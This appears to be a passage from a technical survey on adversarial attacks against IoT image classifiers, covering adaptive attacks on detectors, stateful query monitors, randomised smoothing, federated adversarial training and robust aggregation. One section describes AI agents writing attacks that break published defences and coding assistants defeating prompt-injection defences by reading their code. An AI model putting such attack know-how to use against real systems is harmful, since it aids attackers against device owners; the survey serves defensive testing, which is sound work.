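Tests with fixed attacks reveal little about how well a detector works against an attacker who knows about it. Suppose only one in a hundred of the perturbations that fool the model also keep the detector's score below its threshold. An attack that ignores the detector will rarely find one, so the detector will seem to catch 99% of attacks. An adaptive attack searches specifically for the 1% that evade the detector. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an attack as adaptive only if it takes account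 of the defence's latest version, so a developer who changes the defence has to test it again.

### Ten detectors and thirteen defences

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than people had believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them. Against an attacker with full knowledge, five detectors gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple data sets.

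The detector in the opening example adds an "adversarial" class to the classifier. It forced the attacker to change the digits only about 10% more, from an average Euclidean distance of 2.05 to 2.26. A similar detector uses a separate network. To attack it, Carlini and Wagner combined the two networks into one imaginary classifier with an extra class, whose score was

$$\big(Z_D(x)+1\big)\,\max_j Z_F(x)_j .$$

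Here $Z_F(x)_j$ is the original classifier's score for class $j$, and $Z_D(x)$ is positive when the detector flags an attack. As long as the highest original class score is positive, the extra class scores highest exactly when the detector flags the input. An attack that reaches any other wrong class has therefore fooled both the classifier and the detector. This attack also succeeded every time.

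Even against attackers who didn't know about them, these two detectors had a 40% false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 when set to catch 70% of attacks. At that rate, the camera in the previous section would raise about 35,000 false alarms a day.

Carlini and Wagner warn that the most obvious formula for an adaptive attack often makes a defence look much stronger than it is. Almost no defences came with an adaptive test in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Even so, Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they examined from leading conferences, including several detectors. Using only known techniques, they reduced most of the defended models to the accuracy of a baseline model. The original developers had often tested their defences with an attack designed for a different one.

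One of those techniques threatens detectors that examine internal features, such as Mahalanobis scoring. The attacker picks an ordinary picture $x^*$ of a truck and alters the frog until its features $h$ at an inner layer match the truck's:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \lVert h(x+\delta) - h(x^*) \rVert_2^2 .$$

If an input's features at one layer closely match those of a normal truck, the later layers will classify it as a truck, and a detector that reads the same layer will receive the features of a normal truck.

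### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Detectors have an easier task than classifiers, but the advantage is limited. Tramèr proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) that any detector robust to perturbations of size $\varepsilon$ can be turned into a classifier robust to perturbations of size $\varepsilon/2$.

Take a frog picture $x$ and a detector that is robust on it at 8/255. The system classifies $x$ correctly, and for every picture within 8/255 of it, the system either answers "frog" or rejects the input. An attacker now changes $x$ by up to 4/255, which gives $\hat{x}$. The new classifier works like this:

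1. Run the system on $\hat{x}$. If it accepts the picture, use its answer.
2. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, search all pictures within 4/255 of $\hat{x}$ for one that it accepts, and use the answer for that picture.

The search always succeeds because the original $x$ is within range. Any input it finds is at most 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 from $x$, so the answer must be "frog".

The search makes the classifier impractical. Each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to nine levels within 4/255 of its original value, which gives up to about $10^{2931}$ pictures to search. The theorem therefore assumes unlimited computation at prediction time.

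Tramèr argues that the result still matters because nobody knows how to use extra computation at prediction time to make classifiers more robust. The shortage seems to be in training data, and the construction needs no more data than the detector did. If a detector's published results imply a classifier far better than any known, either its developers have made a breakthrough without noticing, or their tests were too weak. Tramèr found such implications for 12 of 14 published detectors, including three methods from the previous section:

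| Detector | Data | Size of attack, $\varepsilon$ | Robust accuracy implied by published results | Best known classifier at $\varepsilon/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0 (Euclidean) | at least 67% | 54% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST | 4.2 (Euclidean) | at least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis scoring | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 per value | at least 81% | 59% |

The theorem doesn't prove that any particular detector fails, and it allows detectors to withstand attacks twice as large as classifiers can. Results for certified defences, whose robustness is mathematically proven, are consistent with this factor of two. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier reached 39% accuracy against attacks of size 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% against attacks of size 8/255.

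A robust classifier can also be turned into a detector that accepts an input only if the classifier gives the same answer for every picture within $\varepsilon/2$ of it. However, a detector built from that 39% classifier would answer correctly on only 39% of ordinary pictures and reject many of the others.

The proof needs a measure of distance in which the size of two changes combined is never more than the sum of their separate sizes. The size of a printed patch, counted in adjoining pixels, doesn't meet this condition, so Tramèr lists patches as an open problem. The proof also treats the detector as a function of a single input, so it doesn't cover monitors that also use earlier inputs.

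### Attackers who know or control less

The results so far assume an attacker who knows the detector and can set every pixel. Many IoT attackers can't see the detector, can make only a few attempts, or have to produce a physical object or valid network traffic. These limits make attacks harder, but the protection they give varies widely.

In two 2026 studies of AI systems that read web pages, defences worked less well against attackers who planned for them. *What You See Is Not What AI Gets* tested a filter for manipulated pages. About 9% of the manipulated pages got past it when the attacker ignored the filter, and 19.6% did when the attacker optimised against substitute models. Only 8.4% both passed the filter and misled the system behind it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* tested two simple ways of cleaning the input, JPEG compression and added noise. With compression, accuracy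 under attack was 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about the compression and 8.3% when the attacker did. With added noise, it fell from 39.6% to 12.1%.

Detectors are hard to keep secret in mass-produced devices, because an attacker can buy one device, extract its model and detector, and use them to prepare an attack for every device with the same software. Carlini and Wagner also got past detectors without seeing their parameters. They trained a substitute in the same way on similar data, then used adversarial examples made against the substitute to attack the original.

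To make a physical attack, an attacker can average the combined objective over many simulated angles, distances and lighting conditions, then print the resulting patch. The patch has to work in all of them, which leaves the attacker fewer options. To evade a detector like Zhong and colleagues', it would also have to keep activity in the network's early layers low. It is still uncertain how much harder this makes the attack, and Xu and Li list the lack of adaptive tests designed for IoT as one of the field's main gaps.

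Protocol rules did little to hinder *NetGuise* (2026), which disguises internet traffic from censors. It changes traffic only by padding and delaying packets, and it sends no test queries to the censor's classifier. The researchers let the censor retrain on disguised traffic from the previous round, while NetGuise adapted as well. By their measure of evasion, the censor regained 19.6% by retraining in the first round, 10.4% in the second and 3.3% in the fourth. The previous section's consistency rule wouldn't help here either, because NetGuise sends real traffic, whose packet figures always agree.

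### Monitors for repeated queries

An attacker who sees only outputs usually needs many similar queries. The gradient estimate described in the section on compression takes two queries per input value, so one estimate for a 32 by 32 colour picture takes 6,144 queries, all nearly identical. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed looking for this pattern. An encoder network turns each query $x_t$ into a short list of numbers $e(x_t)$, and the monitor calculates the average distance to its $k$ nearest predecessors:

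$$d_k(x_t) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N_k(t)} \lVert e(x_t) - e(x_j) \rVert_2 .$$

A small distance triggers an alarm. The same paper introduced query blinding, a class of attacks designed to get past such monitors.

*Blacklight* (2020) criticised the design because it detected only a small proportion of an attack's queries and cleared its history after each detection, so a persistent attacker with several accounts could continue. Blacklight compares compact fingerprints of queries, and it reduced the success of leading black-box attacks to as little as 0%, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023).

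Those attacks did not adapt. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes newer attacks that do, adjusting the direction and size of each step so that no two queries are similar enough to trigger an alarm. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that some attacks that see only the predicted class can bypass Blacklight.

A bigger problem for IoT, noted in the same paper, is that a series of stills from a surveillance camera may look like an attack. Most fixed sensors produce long runs of similar readings, so a similarity monitor on such a device would raise constant false alarms. Storing a 32-byte fingerprint of one picture per second would also take 2.8 MB a day, nearly twice the nRF54L15's permanent storage. These monitors are better suited to a gateway or cloud service that receives varied pictures from many users.

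Similarity monitors also miss attackers who don't need similar queries. A monitor would be unlikely to flag the ordinary pictures in Huckelberry and colleagues' copying attack, and the attacker has to send each finished adversarial picture to the device only once. Some copying methods generate chains of similar queries, which a monitor has a better chance of catching.

### Attacks written by AI agents

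In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each one must be carefully adjusted to the defence it targets. Tramèr and Carlini later helped to build *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that measures how far AI can do this work. It gives an AI agent the source code of a defence, 1,000 pictures and a perturbation limit (8/255 for CIFAR-10), and the agent must write a program that produces adversarial pictures. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half the normal value.

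The benchmark contains 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 simplified ones from a course. The agents worked in four steps: run the defence, make it differentiable, attack it with FGSM, and extend the attack to PGD. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the research code, completed these steps for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 defences, respectively. Many of the failures were programming problems. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

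In the conference version later that year, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defences and that a combination of agents broke 37%. Those models are now more than a year old, and AI has become much better at programming, so current models can probably break a far higher share.

Newer results on other targets support this. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents received a library of attacks on language models and a script for scoring new ones. Without human help, they designed algorithms that outperformed all of the more than 30 existing methods. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* used coding assistants such as Claude Code to attack three defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. The assistants worked out the defences' logic from the code and raised attack success by up to 50 to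 60%. Google has also seen state-backed hackers and criminal groups use teams of AI agents in their operations, according to Arghire (2026) in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*.

A developer should therefore not rely on IoT attackers lacking the skill to write an adaptive attack. Access is still an obstacle. The agents in AutoAdvExBench started with the defence's code and a working model, which an IoT attacker first has to extract from a device. An agent also can't remove the physical limits on a patch. But developers already have the code, and for a few dollars they can have an agent attack their own detector before release. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) offers a more conventional tool with over 50 attacks and a check for gradient masking.

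### Randomised smoothing

Adaptive tests can only show that known attacks fail. Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee for each input, whatever attack somebody invents later. Talluri credits Cohen and colleagues with establishing the method. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f_\theta(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

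If the winning class has a probability of at least $p > 1/2$, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the answer. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.933)$ is about 1.5. The guarantee is that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. Developers normally train the network on noisy inputs so that it can handle the copies.

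A device can't calculate $p$ exactly, so it has to estimate it from $n$ copies. Even if all $n$ give the same answer, the most that can be said with 99.9% confidence is that $p$ is at least $0.001^{1/n}$. The table gives the resulting radius for $\sigma = 0.25$, with input values from 0 to 1. Time and energy are multiples of the 260 milliseconds and 9.5 millijoules that one CIFAR-10 prediction took on the smaller chip in the previous section.

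| Noisy copies, all agreeing | Lower limit for $p$ | Radius $R$ | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.001 | 2.6 s | 0.095 J |
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 | 26 s | 0.95 J |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.62 | 4.3 min | 9.5 J |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 | 7.2 h | 950 J |

The setting in the last row would use more than a third of a typical coin cell's energy on one picture, and the guaranteed radius would still be smaller than the usual test attack. That attack changes all 3,072 values by 8/255, which gives a Euclidean length of 1.74. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives a length of 1.73, so the guarantee doesn't cover printed patches either.

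For small devices, developers therefore mostly use smoothing offline, to measure on a server what share of test pictures a model can certify. That figure applies only to the vote over many noisy copies of each picture, so a microcontroller that runs the same network once per picture gets no guarantee from it. A gateway with a GPU could process a hundred copies together, at least for the few inputs that a sensor's own detector forwards.

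## Can small devices share the work of adversarial training?

If the training data can't leave the devices, a server can't do the adversarial training for them. A single device usually can't do it alone either, because adversarial training needs more data than one device collects. In federated adversarial training, many devices train one robust model together by exchanging model weights instead of data. Every device, including the least powerful, has to generate adversarial examples during training.

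### One round of training

A round works as in ordinary federated learning, except that the clients train adversarially. Each client runs PGD against its copy of the model to turn a batch of its own images into adversarial examples, then updates the weights on those examples. It repeats this for a fixed number of batches before returning the weights.

The server can't average until the slowest client has finished. If each client trains on $E$ batches with $n$ PGD steps, one forward and backward pass takes $F$ operations, and client $k$ performs $P_k$ operations per second, the computing time for a round is

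$$T_{\text{round}} = \max_k \frac{E\,(n+1)\,F}{P_k}.$$

In the *FedProphet* experiments (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), each selected client trained on 30 batches per round with ten PGD steps per batch. That takes 330 forward and backward passes per round, compared with 30 without PGD. In the device pool used for small images, the fastest device has 37 times the peak speed of the slowest, so if both did equal work, the fastest would spend about 97% of the round waiting for the slowest.

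A client with too little memory can swap, keeping part of the model and its activations in storage and fetching them when needed. PGD multiplies these transfers too. If each pass moves 100 MB and the storage delivers 1.5 GB per second, transfers take 2 seconds per round in ordinary training and 22 seconds with PGD-10.

If devices with little computing power skip adversarial training, the shared model loses much of its robustness. In *FADE*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a CIFAR-10 model with 100 clients. Its accuracy under PGD attack was 33.3% when all the clients trained adversarially, but 19.2% when only 20 did and the rest trained on ordinary images.

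### Merging defences against different attacks

In *FDA³*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2020) proposed an early version for industrial devices. They expected devices in different places to face different attacks, and wanted every device to benefit from what the others had learned.

Each device collects inputs that its model classifies with high confidence and uses the model's own answers as labels. The cloud keeps a library of known attacks and tells the device which one to download. The device creates adversarial versions of its inputs, trains on the original and adversarial inputs with equal weight, and sends its gradients to the cloud after every batch. The cloud averages the gradients and returns an updated model.

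The main experiment had ten devices with 100 pictures each. Song and colleagues assigned each of five attacks, including FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, to two devices. On MNIST, the merged model was 13.5 percentage points more accurate under DeepFool than a model one device trained only on DeepFool examples. Under SimBA, an attack no device had trained on, the merged model scored 73.8%, compared with 71.9% for a device that had trained alone on all five attacks.

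Adding devices improved accuracy under attack, especially on CIFAR-10. Going from 10 to 50 devices there raised accuracy from 73.5% to 81.3% under an iterated version of FGSM, and from 42.2% to 49.1% under SimBA.

Part of this gain probably comes from the extra data rather than from combining defences. The merged model learned from 1,000 different pictures, while each device that trained alone had only 100. Song and colleagues simulated all the devices on one workstation with a desktop GPU. They limited the number of stored pictures to reflect the devices' small memories, but did not limit the memory used for training.

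The attacks were weak as well. Song and colleagues created all the adversarial examples on the initial model because they assumed that attackers need longer to extract a model than the devices need to replace it. But every device receives each new version, so an attacker who controls one device could have white-box access from the start. High confidence is also a poor test of whether an input is clean, because a device that confidently misclassifies an adversarial example adds it to the training data with the wrong label.

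### Copying robustness from strong clients

FedRBN, a method that Hong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Robustness Propagation*, introduced, lets strong clients run the attacks and passes some of the resulting robustness to weak ones. It uses batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales a network's internal values:

$$\mathrm{BN}(x) = w\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + b .$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and spread of the values, and training adjusts $w$ and $b$. Adversarial pictures produce a different mean and spread from clean ones, so a strong client keeps two sets of statistics, one for each kind of picture. A weak client has no adversarial pictures from which to calculate the second set. The server estimates it from the set $S$ of strong clients:

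$$\hat\mu_{a,k} = \sum_{j \in S} \alpha_j\, \mu_{a,j}, \qquad \sum_{j \in S} \alpha_j = 1,$$

and does the same for the variance. The weight $\alpha_j$ is larger if the clean statistics of clients $j$ and $k$ are similar, which suggests that their data are similar too. The weak client then trains on clean pictures only, but runs each batch through the network twice, once with each set of statistics.

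With seven PGD steps, a strong client does about eight times as much work as in ordinary training, and a weak client does twice as much. If one client in five is strong, the average is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2 times the work of ordinary training, or 40% of the average if all clients ran the attack. Hong and colleagues report operation counts that agree with this.

They tested the method with 50 clients whose pictures of digits came from five sources, such as handwriting and house numbers. When all clients trained adversarially, accuracy under PGD was 62.0%. When one in five did, it was 55.8%, about 13 points higher than when the server simply averaged the clients' weights. In the same comparison under AutoAttack, accuracy was 48.3% with the method and 32.9% with simple averaging.

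The method worked much less well on Caltech-256, a set of larger photographs in 256 classes. The trained model classified 78.4% of unaltered pictures correctly, but only 3.1% under a 20-step PGD attack and none under AutoAttack. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the many clients that lacked the resources for adversarial training. However, their device specifications imply that about a third of the clients had enough free memory for it, while a fifth was enough in the digit experiment.

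A more likely reason is that the clients' pictures were spread unevenly across classes. Hong and colleagues' clients all had pictures of the same ten digits in different styles, and the method assumes that clients differ in this way. In the Caltech-256 test, 80% of a client's pictures came from about a fifth of the classes, so one client's adversarial statistics may have been of little use to a client with other classes.

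FedRBN also doesn't save memory. A weak client still has to train the whole model.

### Training a slice of the model

Another approach gives each client a narrower version of the model. In *HeteroFL* (2020), a weak client trains only some of the neurons in each layer. A version with half the neurons in each layer has about a quarter of the weights, because each layer has half as many inputs and half as many outputs.

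HeteroFL always gives a client the same slice of the model. Suppose a layer has five neurons, *a* to *e*. A weak client trains *a*, *b* and *c*, and a stronger one trains *a* to *d*. Neuron *d* is never trained on the weak client's data, and no client trains *e* unless it can hold the whole model.

Alam, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *FedRolex*, move the slice along by one neuron in every round. If client $n$ can train the share $\beta_n$ of a layer with $K$ neurons, it trains these neurons in round $j$:

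$$S_n^{(j)} = \{(j+i) \bmod K : 0 \le i < \lfloor \beta_n K \rfloor\}.$$

In one round, the strong client might train *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and the weak one *c*, *d* and *e*. In the next, the strong client trains *b*, *c*, *d* and *e*, and the weak one *d*, *e* and *a*. The server averages each neuron's updates over the clients that trained it. All neurons are trained equally often, and the complete model can be larger than any client could train. An older method, Federated Dropout, picks the neurons at random. With 100 possible slices, random selection takes about 500 rounds on average to use every slice at least once, while the moving slice takes 100.

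Training slices of a model on separate clients is better suited to ordinary training than to adversarial training, because each client looks for perturbations that fool its own slice, and the complete model may be vulnerable to different ones. Tang and colleagues call this mismatch between the local and global goals "objective inconsistency".

### Training one module at a time

A network can also be divided into modules, which are groups of consecutive layers. Each module gets a temporary output layer, so a client can train it without the layers that follow. To attack a module, the client perturbs the module's input instead of the image. The PGD steps stay within that module, so the earlier modules need only one forward pass per batch.

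In FADE, each client divides the model into modules according to its memory and trains one of them at random in each round. Dividing the model into two modules reduced the memory requirement by more than 40%, and dividing it into four reduced it by more than 70%. Computation fell by 50 to 75%. On CIFAR-10, a mixture of clients with one to four modules reached 32.0% accuracy under PGD, close to the 33.3% reached when every client trained the whole model.

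But FADE's memory figures include only weights. The first two layers of VGG-16, the image classifier from the section on detectors, have fewer than 40,000 weights, yet training them on 64 pictures takes about 56 MB of memory, nearly all of it for activations.

### How FedProphet divides a model

FedProphet counts weights, gradients, the optimiser's stored values and activations. The server adds layers to a module until the next one would exceed the memory that every client can spare, then starts a new module. With a limit of 60 MB, VGG-16 splits into seven modules:

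| Module | Layers | Memory for training | Operations per forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 55.8 MB | 2.6 billion |
| 2 | 3–5 | 46.1 MB | 4.9 billion |
| 3 | 6–8 | 50.4 MB | 6.0 billion |
| 4 | 9 | 34.7 MB | 2.4 billion |
| 5 | 10 | 33.1 MB | 2.4 billion |
| 6 | 11–12 | 59.3 MB | 1.2 billion |
| 7 | 13–16 | 36.1 MB | 0.6 billion |

Training the whole network at once would take 302 MB. The clients train module 1 until it stops improving, freeze its weights, and move on to module 2.

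### From robust modules to a robust model

The complete model is robust if no module lets a perturbation grow beyond what the next module can handle. Let $z_m$ be the output of module $m$, with $z_0$ the picture, and let $\varepsilon_0$ be the size of the attack on the picture. For every module except the last, there must be a limit $\varepsilon_m$ such that

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon_{m-1}} \lVert z_m(z_{m-1}+\delta) - z_m(z_{m-1}) \rVert \le \varepsilon_m .$$

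The last module must give the right answer for any change in its input up to $\varepsilon_{M-1}$, where $M$ is the number of modules.

Adversarial training with a temporary output layer doesn't guarantee that a module's output will stay nearly the same when its input is perturbed. Suppose the module has two output values and the temporary layer uses only their difference. A perturbation that raises both values by 5 doesn't change the temporary layer's answer, but it gives the next module a very different input.

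FedProphet therefore adds a penalty for large outputs to the training loss:

$$L_m = L_{\text{CE}}(\text{temporary output},\, y) + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert z_m \rVert_2^2 .$$

The penalty makes the loss curve upwards in every direction, so a large change in the outputs must eventually raise it. If the attack can raise the loss by at most $c$, and the loss has slope $g$ with respect to the outputs, then

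$$\lVert \Delta z_m \rVert_2 \le \frac{g}{\mu} + \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\mu} + \frac{g^2}{\mu^2}} .$$

This bound is loose in practice. Tang and colleagues got the best results with $\mu = 10^{-5}$ and found that values of $10^{-4}$ or more could make training fail. With $\mu = 10^{-5}$ and $c = 0.5$, the bound on the change is at least 316. The real changes are probably much smaller, because the classification loss also adds curvature for most inputs.

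### Choosing the size of the attack

FedProphet sets the size of the perturbation used to train each module by measuring how much perturbations typically change the output of the finished module, then multiplying that by a factor $\alpha$, which starts low, for example at 0.3. Training each module against the largest possible perturbation would reduce accuracy too much or make training fail.

After each round, the server divides clean accuracy by accuracy under attack and compares the ratio with that of the previous module. If the ratio is more than 5% higher, robustness is lagging, and the server raises $\alpha$ by 0.1. If it is more than 5% lower, the server reduces $\alpha$ by 0.1. Suppose the previous module ended with 70% clean accuracy and 50% accuracy under attack, a ratio of 1.4. If the current figures are 75% and 48%, the ratio is 1.56, so the server raises $\alpha$ and the next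 round uses stronger attacks.

On Caltech-256, this adjustment raised robust accuracy from 10.8% to 19.7% but lowered clean accuracy from 60.0% to 45.0%. It also allows training attacks smaller than the condition for a robust model requires, so the modules may not meet that condition. FedProphet's accuracy under attack, rather than the proof, is therefore the evidence that it works.

### Extra modules for strong clients

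Strong clients also train later modules together with the current one, which brings their training goal closer to that of the complete model. Each client gets as many modules as fit in its free memory, as long as it can finish training them by the time the slowest client finishes one.

For example, while the slowest client trains module 1, which takes 2.6 billion operations per forward pass, a client three times as fast can do 7.8 billion in the same time. Modules 1 and 2 together take 7.5 billion, so the faster client trains both if it has about 100 MB free. The server averages each module over the clients that trained it.

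FedProphet depends heavily on these clients. Without the extra modules, clean accuracy on Caltech-256 fell from 45.0% to 14.7%, and robust accuracy from 19.7% to 7.9%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by 6 points and robust accuracy by 2. A fleet of equally weak devices could therefore get worse results than those in the main experiments.

### Comparing the methods

Tang and colleagues simulated 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. They used VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 and the larger ResNet-34 for Caltech-256, and measured robust accuracy with a 20-step PGD attack at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. The small models in the first row need about a fifth as much training memory as the large models.

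| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | Caltech-256 clean | Caltech-256 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, trained whole | 66.6% | 54.3% | 25.6% | 13.5% |
| Large model, trained whole | 79.7% | 56.8% | 46.6% | 19.8% |
| HeteroFL | 51.6% | 39.4% | 27.8% | 8.7% |
| Federated Dropout | 65.9% | 54.2% | 27.1% | 11.9% |
| FedRolex | 67.1% | 54.1% | 30.2% | 11.8% |
| FedRBN | 84.8% | 42.9% | 78.4% | 3.1% |
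| FedProphet | 77.8% | 59.2% | 45.0% | 19.7% |

Training a large model in slices was hardly better than training a small model whole. On CIFAR-10, FedRolex, which trains in slices, gained half a percentage point of clean accuracy over the small model but was slightly less robust. The devices would also have to run the large model for every prediction, so a developer who can't train the large model properly should choose the small one.

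FedProphet nearly matched the large model trained whole, and its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 2.4 points higher. It beat the small model by 11 points in clean accuracy and 5 points in robust accuracy. Whether these gains are worthwhile depends on the device, because VGG-16 uses all of its about 15 million weights for every prediction.

When Tang and colleagues selected weak devices more often, FedProphet's robust accuracy on Caltech-256 fell to 14.9%, about 5 points below the large model's.

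### Are the speedups real?

FedProphet trained 2.4 times as fast as whole-model training on CIFAR-10, taking about 26 hours instead of 61, and 10.8 times as fast on Caltech-256. With more weak devices, it was 1.9 and 7.7 times as fast.

These times appear to be calculated rather than measured on the devices. Tang and colleagues list the peak speed, memory and storage bandwidth of ten devices for each dataset, then multiply speed and memory by random factors to imitate other programs running at the same time. The 60 MB is also a theoretical estimate of what training needs, and it excludes the overhead of real software.

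The speedup also depends on whether training the whole model would require swapping. A client with too little memory has to swap, and FedProphet is faster mainly because it avoids those transfers. A client with 302 MB free doesn't need to swap, so FedProphet is unlikely to speed up its training as much. FedProphet may also need many more rounds, up to 500 for each of the seven modules, compared with 500 in total for whole-model training.

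### Newer methods and a test on real hardware

Qi, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Lorica*, measured training on real devices, including a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for vehicles and robots. They start from a large pretrained image model, freeze its weights, and add small trainable layers. Clients share these layers, but each keeps its own final classification layer to suit its data. For ViT-B, a client trains about 1 million weights instead of 85 million.

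| On the Jetson AGX Orin, with ViT-B | Training all weights | Lorica |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 4.9 GB | 2.7 GB |
| Time per pass through the data | 1,130 s | 800 s |
| Time to upload an update | 13.8 s | 0.7 s |

Training time falls by only 29% even though the client trains about 1% of the weights, probably because the attack still requires gradients through all the frozen layers. At 800 seconds per pass, the 250 passes in the main experiment would take about 56 hours on this device.

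Qi and colleagues measured accuracy in a simulation on four server GPUs. Lorica reached 60.8% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 57.5% under attack, but one of the methods it beat scored 39.3% without an attack and 42.5% under the PGD attack. A model should not do better under attack, so the comparison may exaggerate Lorica's advantage.

Other recent work tries to make up for scarce or uneven data. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) gives every client part of a small shared dataset with equal numbers of each class. This requires some data that the clients are allowed to share. Hossain, Fime and Imteaj (2026), in *When Data is Scarce, Learn to Adapt*, train a model that can adapt to clients with little data. They found that putting more weight on robustness slightly lowered clean accuracy, which is the usual tradeoff.

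Adversarial training can add less time to a round than the formula above suggests if other work takes up much of the round. In the system for industrial devices described in *Zero-Trust Agentic Federated Learning for Secure IIoT Defense Systems* (2025), a round took 28.2 seconds, about twice as long as with plain averaging, and adversarial training accounted for 6.9 of those seconds.

### Microcontrollers remain out of reach

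In these studies, "edge device" means a phone, a laptop or a small computer with a GPU. The weakest devices in FedProphet's pool have 1 GB of memory. FedProphet's 60 MB limit is over 200 times the working memory of the nRF54L15 and 14 times that of the much larger STM32N647A0.

Smaller batches would not solve this, because they shrink the activations but not the weights. Some VGG-16 layers have 2.4 million weights each. One such layer takes up 9.4 MB at 32 bits per weight, and about 28 MB with the gradients and the optimiser's values. FedProphet can't divide a layer, so even a module with only one of these layers would be too large. The nRF54L15 would also need almost two hours per round for the forward passes through module 1 alone, at one multiplication per clock cycle.

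A network designed for microcontrollers would need far less, and some chips might be able to train it if it were divided into modules. FADE and FedProphet did not test this.

Researchers have further reduced the memory needed for ordinary federated training. In *FTTE*, Tenison, Murphy and colleagues (2025) have the server choose which weights to train so that the update fits on the client with the least memory. *When foresight pruning meets zeroth-order optimization* (2025) avoids the backward pass and uses a ninth of the memory.

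Neither method includes adversarial training, and PGD would undo part of the savings because its backward pass must run through every layer. Without a backward pass, the device would have to estimate the gradient, which takes 6,144 forward passes for each PGD step on one CIFAR-10 image.

For sensors with microcontrollers, making the gateways the clients is more practical. The sensors send their readings to the gateway in the same building, and the gateways train together, so the raw data never leave the site. A gateway with 16 GB of memory can train VGG-16 without splitting it into slices or modules. The sensors then receive a finished model small enough for them to run.

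## Can federated learning withstand compromised devices?

Federated learning, with or without adversarial training, relies on clients to return honest updates, but a compromised client can return anything. Suppose five clients send updates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 50 for one weight. The average is 10.8, although four of the five updates are about 1. The median is 1.0, and it would still be 1.0 if the compromised client sent 50 million.

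### Rules that limit outliers

Suppose $n$ clients each send an update $g_i$, a list of $d$ numbers, one for each weight, and $f$ of the clients are malicious.

With the median rule, the server sorts the $n$ values for each weight and takes the middle one. With the trimmed mean, the server also sorts the values, but it drops a fixed number at each end and averages the rest. In the example, dropping one value at each end leaves 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, which average 1.03. The operator has to choose in advance how many values to drop at each end, and the protection fails if there are more attackers than that.

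Krum compares whole updates. It gives each update a score, the sum of its squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours $N_i$, and keeps only the update with the lowest score:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert_2^2 .$$

With one attacker among the five clients, each update's score is a sum over two neighbours. An update of 1.0 scores 0.01, and the update of 50 scores about 4,792. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several low-scoring updates. *FedGreed* (2025) points out that the operator of Multi-Krum has to specify the maximum number of attackers.

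FLTrust relies on a trusted reference. The server trains on a small, clean data set of its own and obtains an update $g_0$. Each client then gets a trust score $S_i$, which depends on how closely its update points in the same direction as the server's:

$$S_i = \max\big(0,\, \cos(g_i, g_0)\big), \qquad g = \frac{1}{\sum_j S_j}\sum_i S_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i .$$

The fraction rescales every update to the length of the server's update. If the server's update is 1.0, the attacker's update of 50 shrinks to 1.0, and an update of −50 would get a trust score of zero.

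The table shows the limits and the growth in server work that Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, list for these rules.

| Rule | Result for the five updates | Attackers tolerated among 100 clients | Server work grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10.8 | 0 | $dn$ |
| Median | 1.0 | 49 | $dn$ |
| Trimmed mean | 1.03 | up to 49, if it trims that many | $dn \log n$ |
| Krum | 1.0 | 48 | $dn^2$ |
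| FLTrust | 1.0 | no fixed limit | $dn$, plus the server's own training |

These limits assume that honest clients have similar data. FLTrust has no fixed limit because it relies on the server's data rather than an honest majority.

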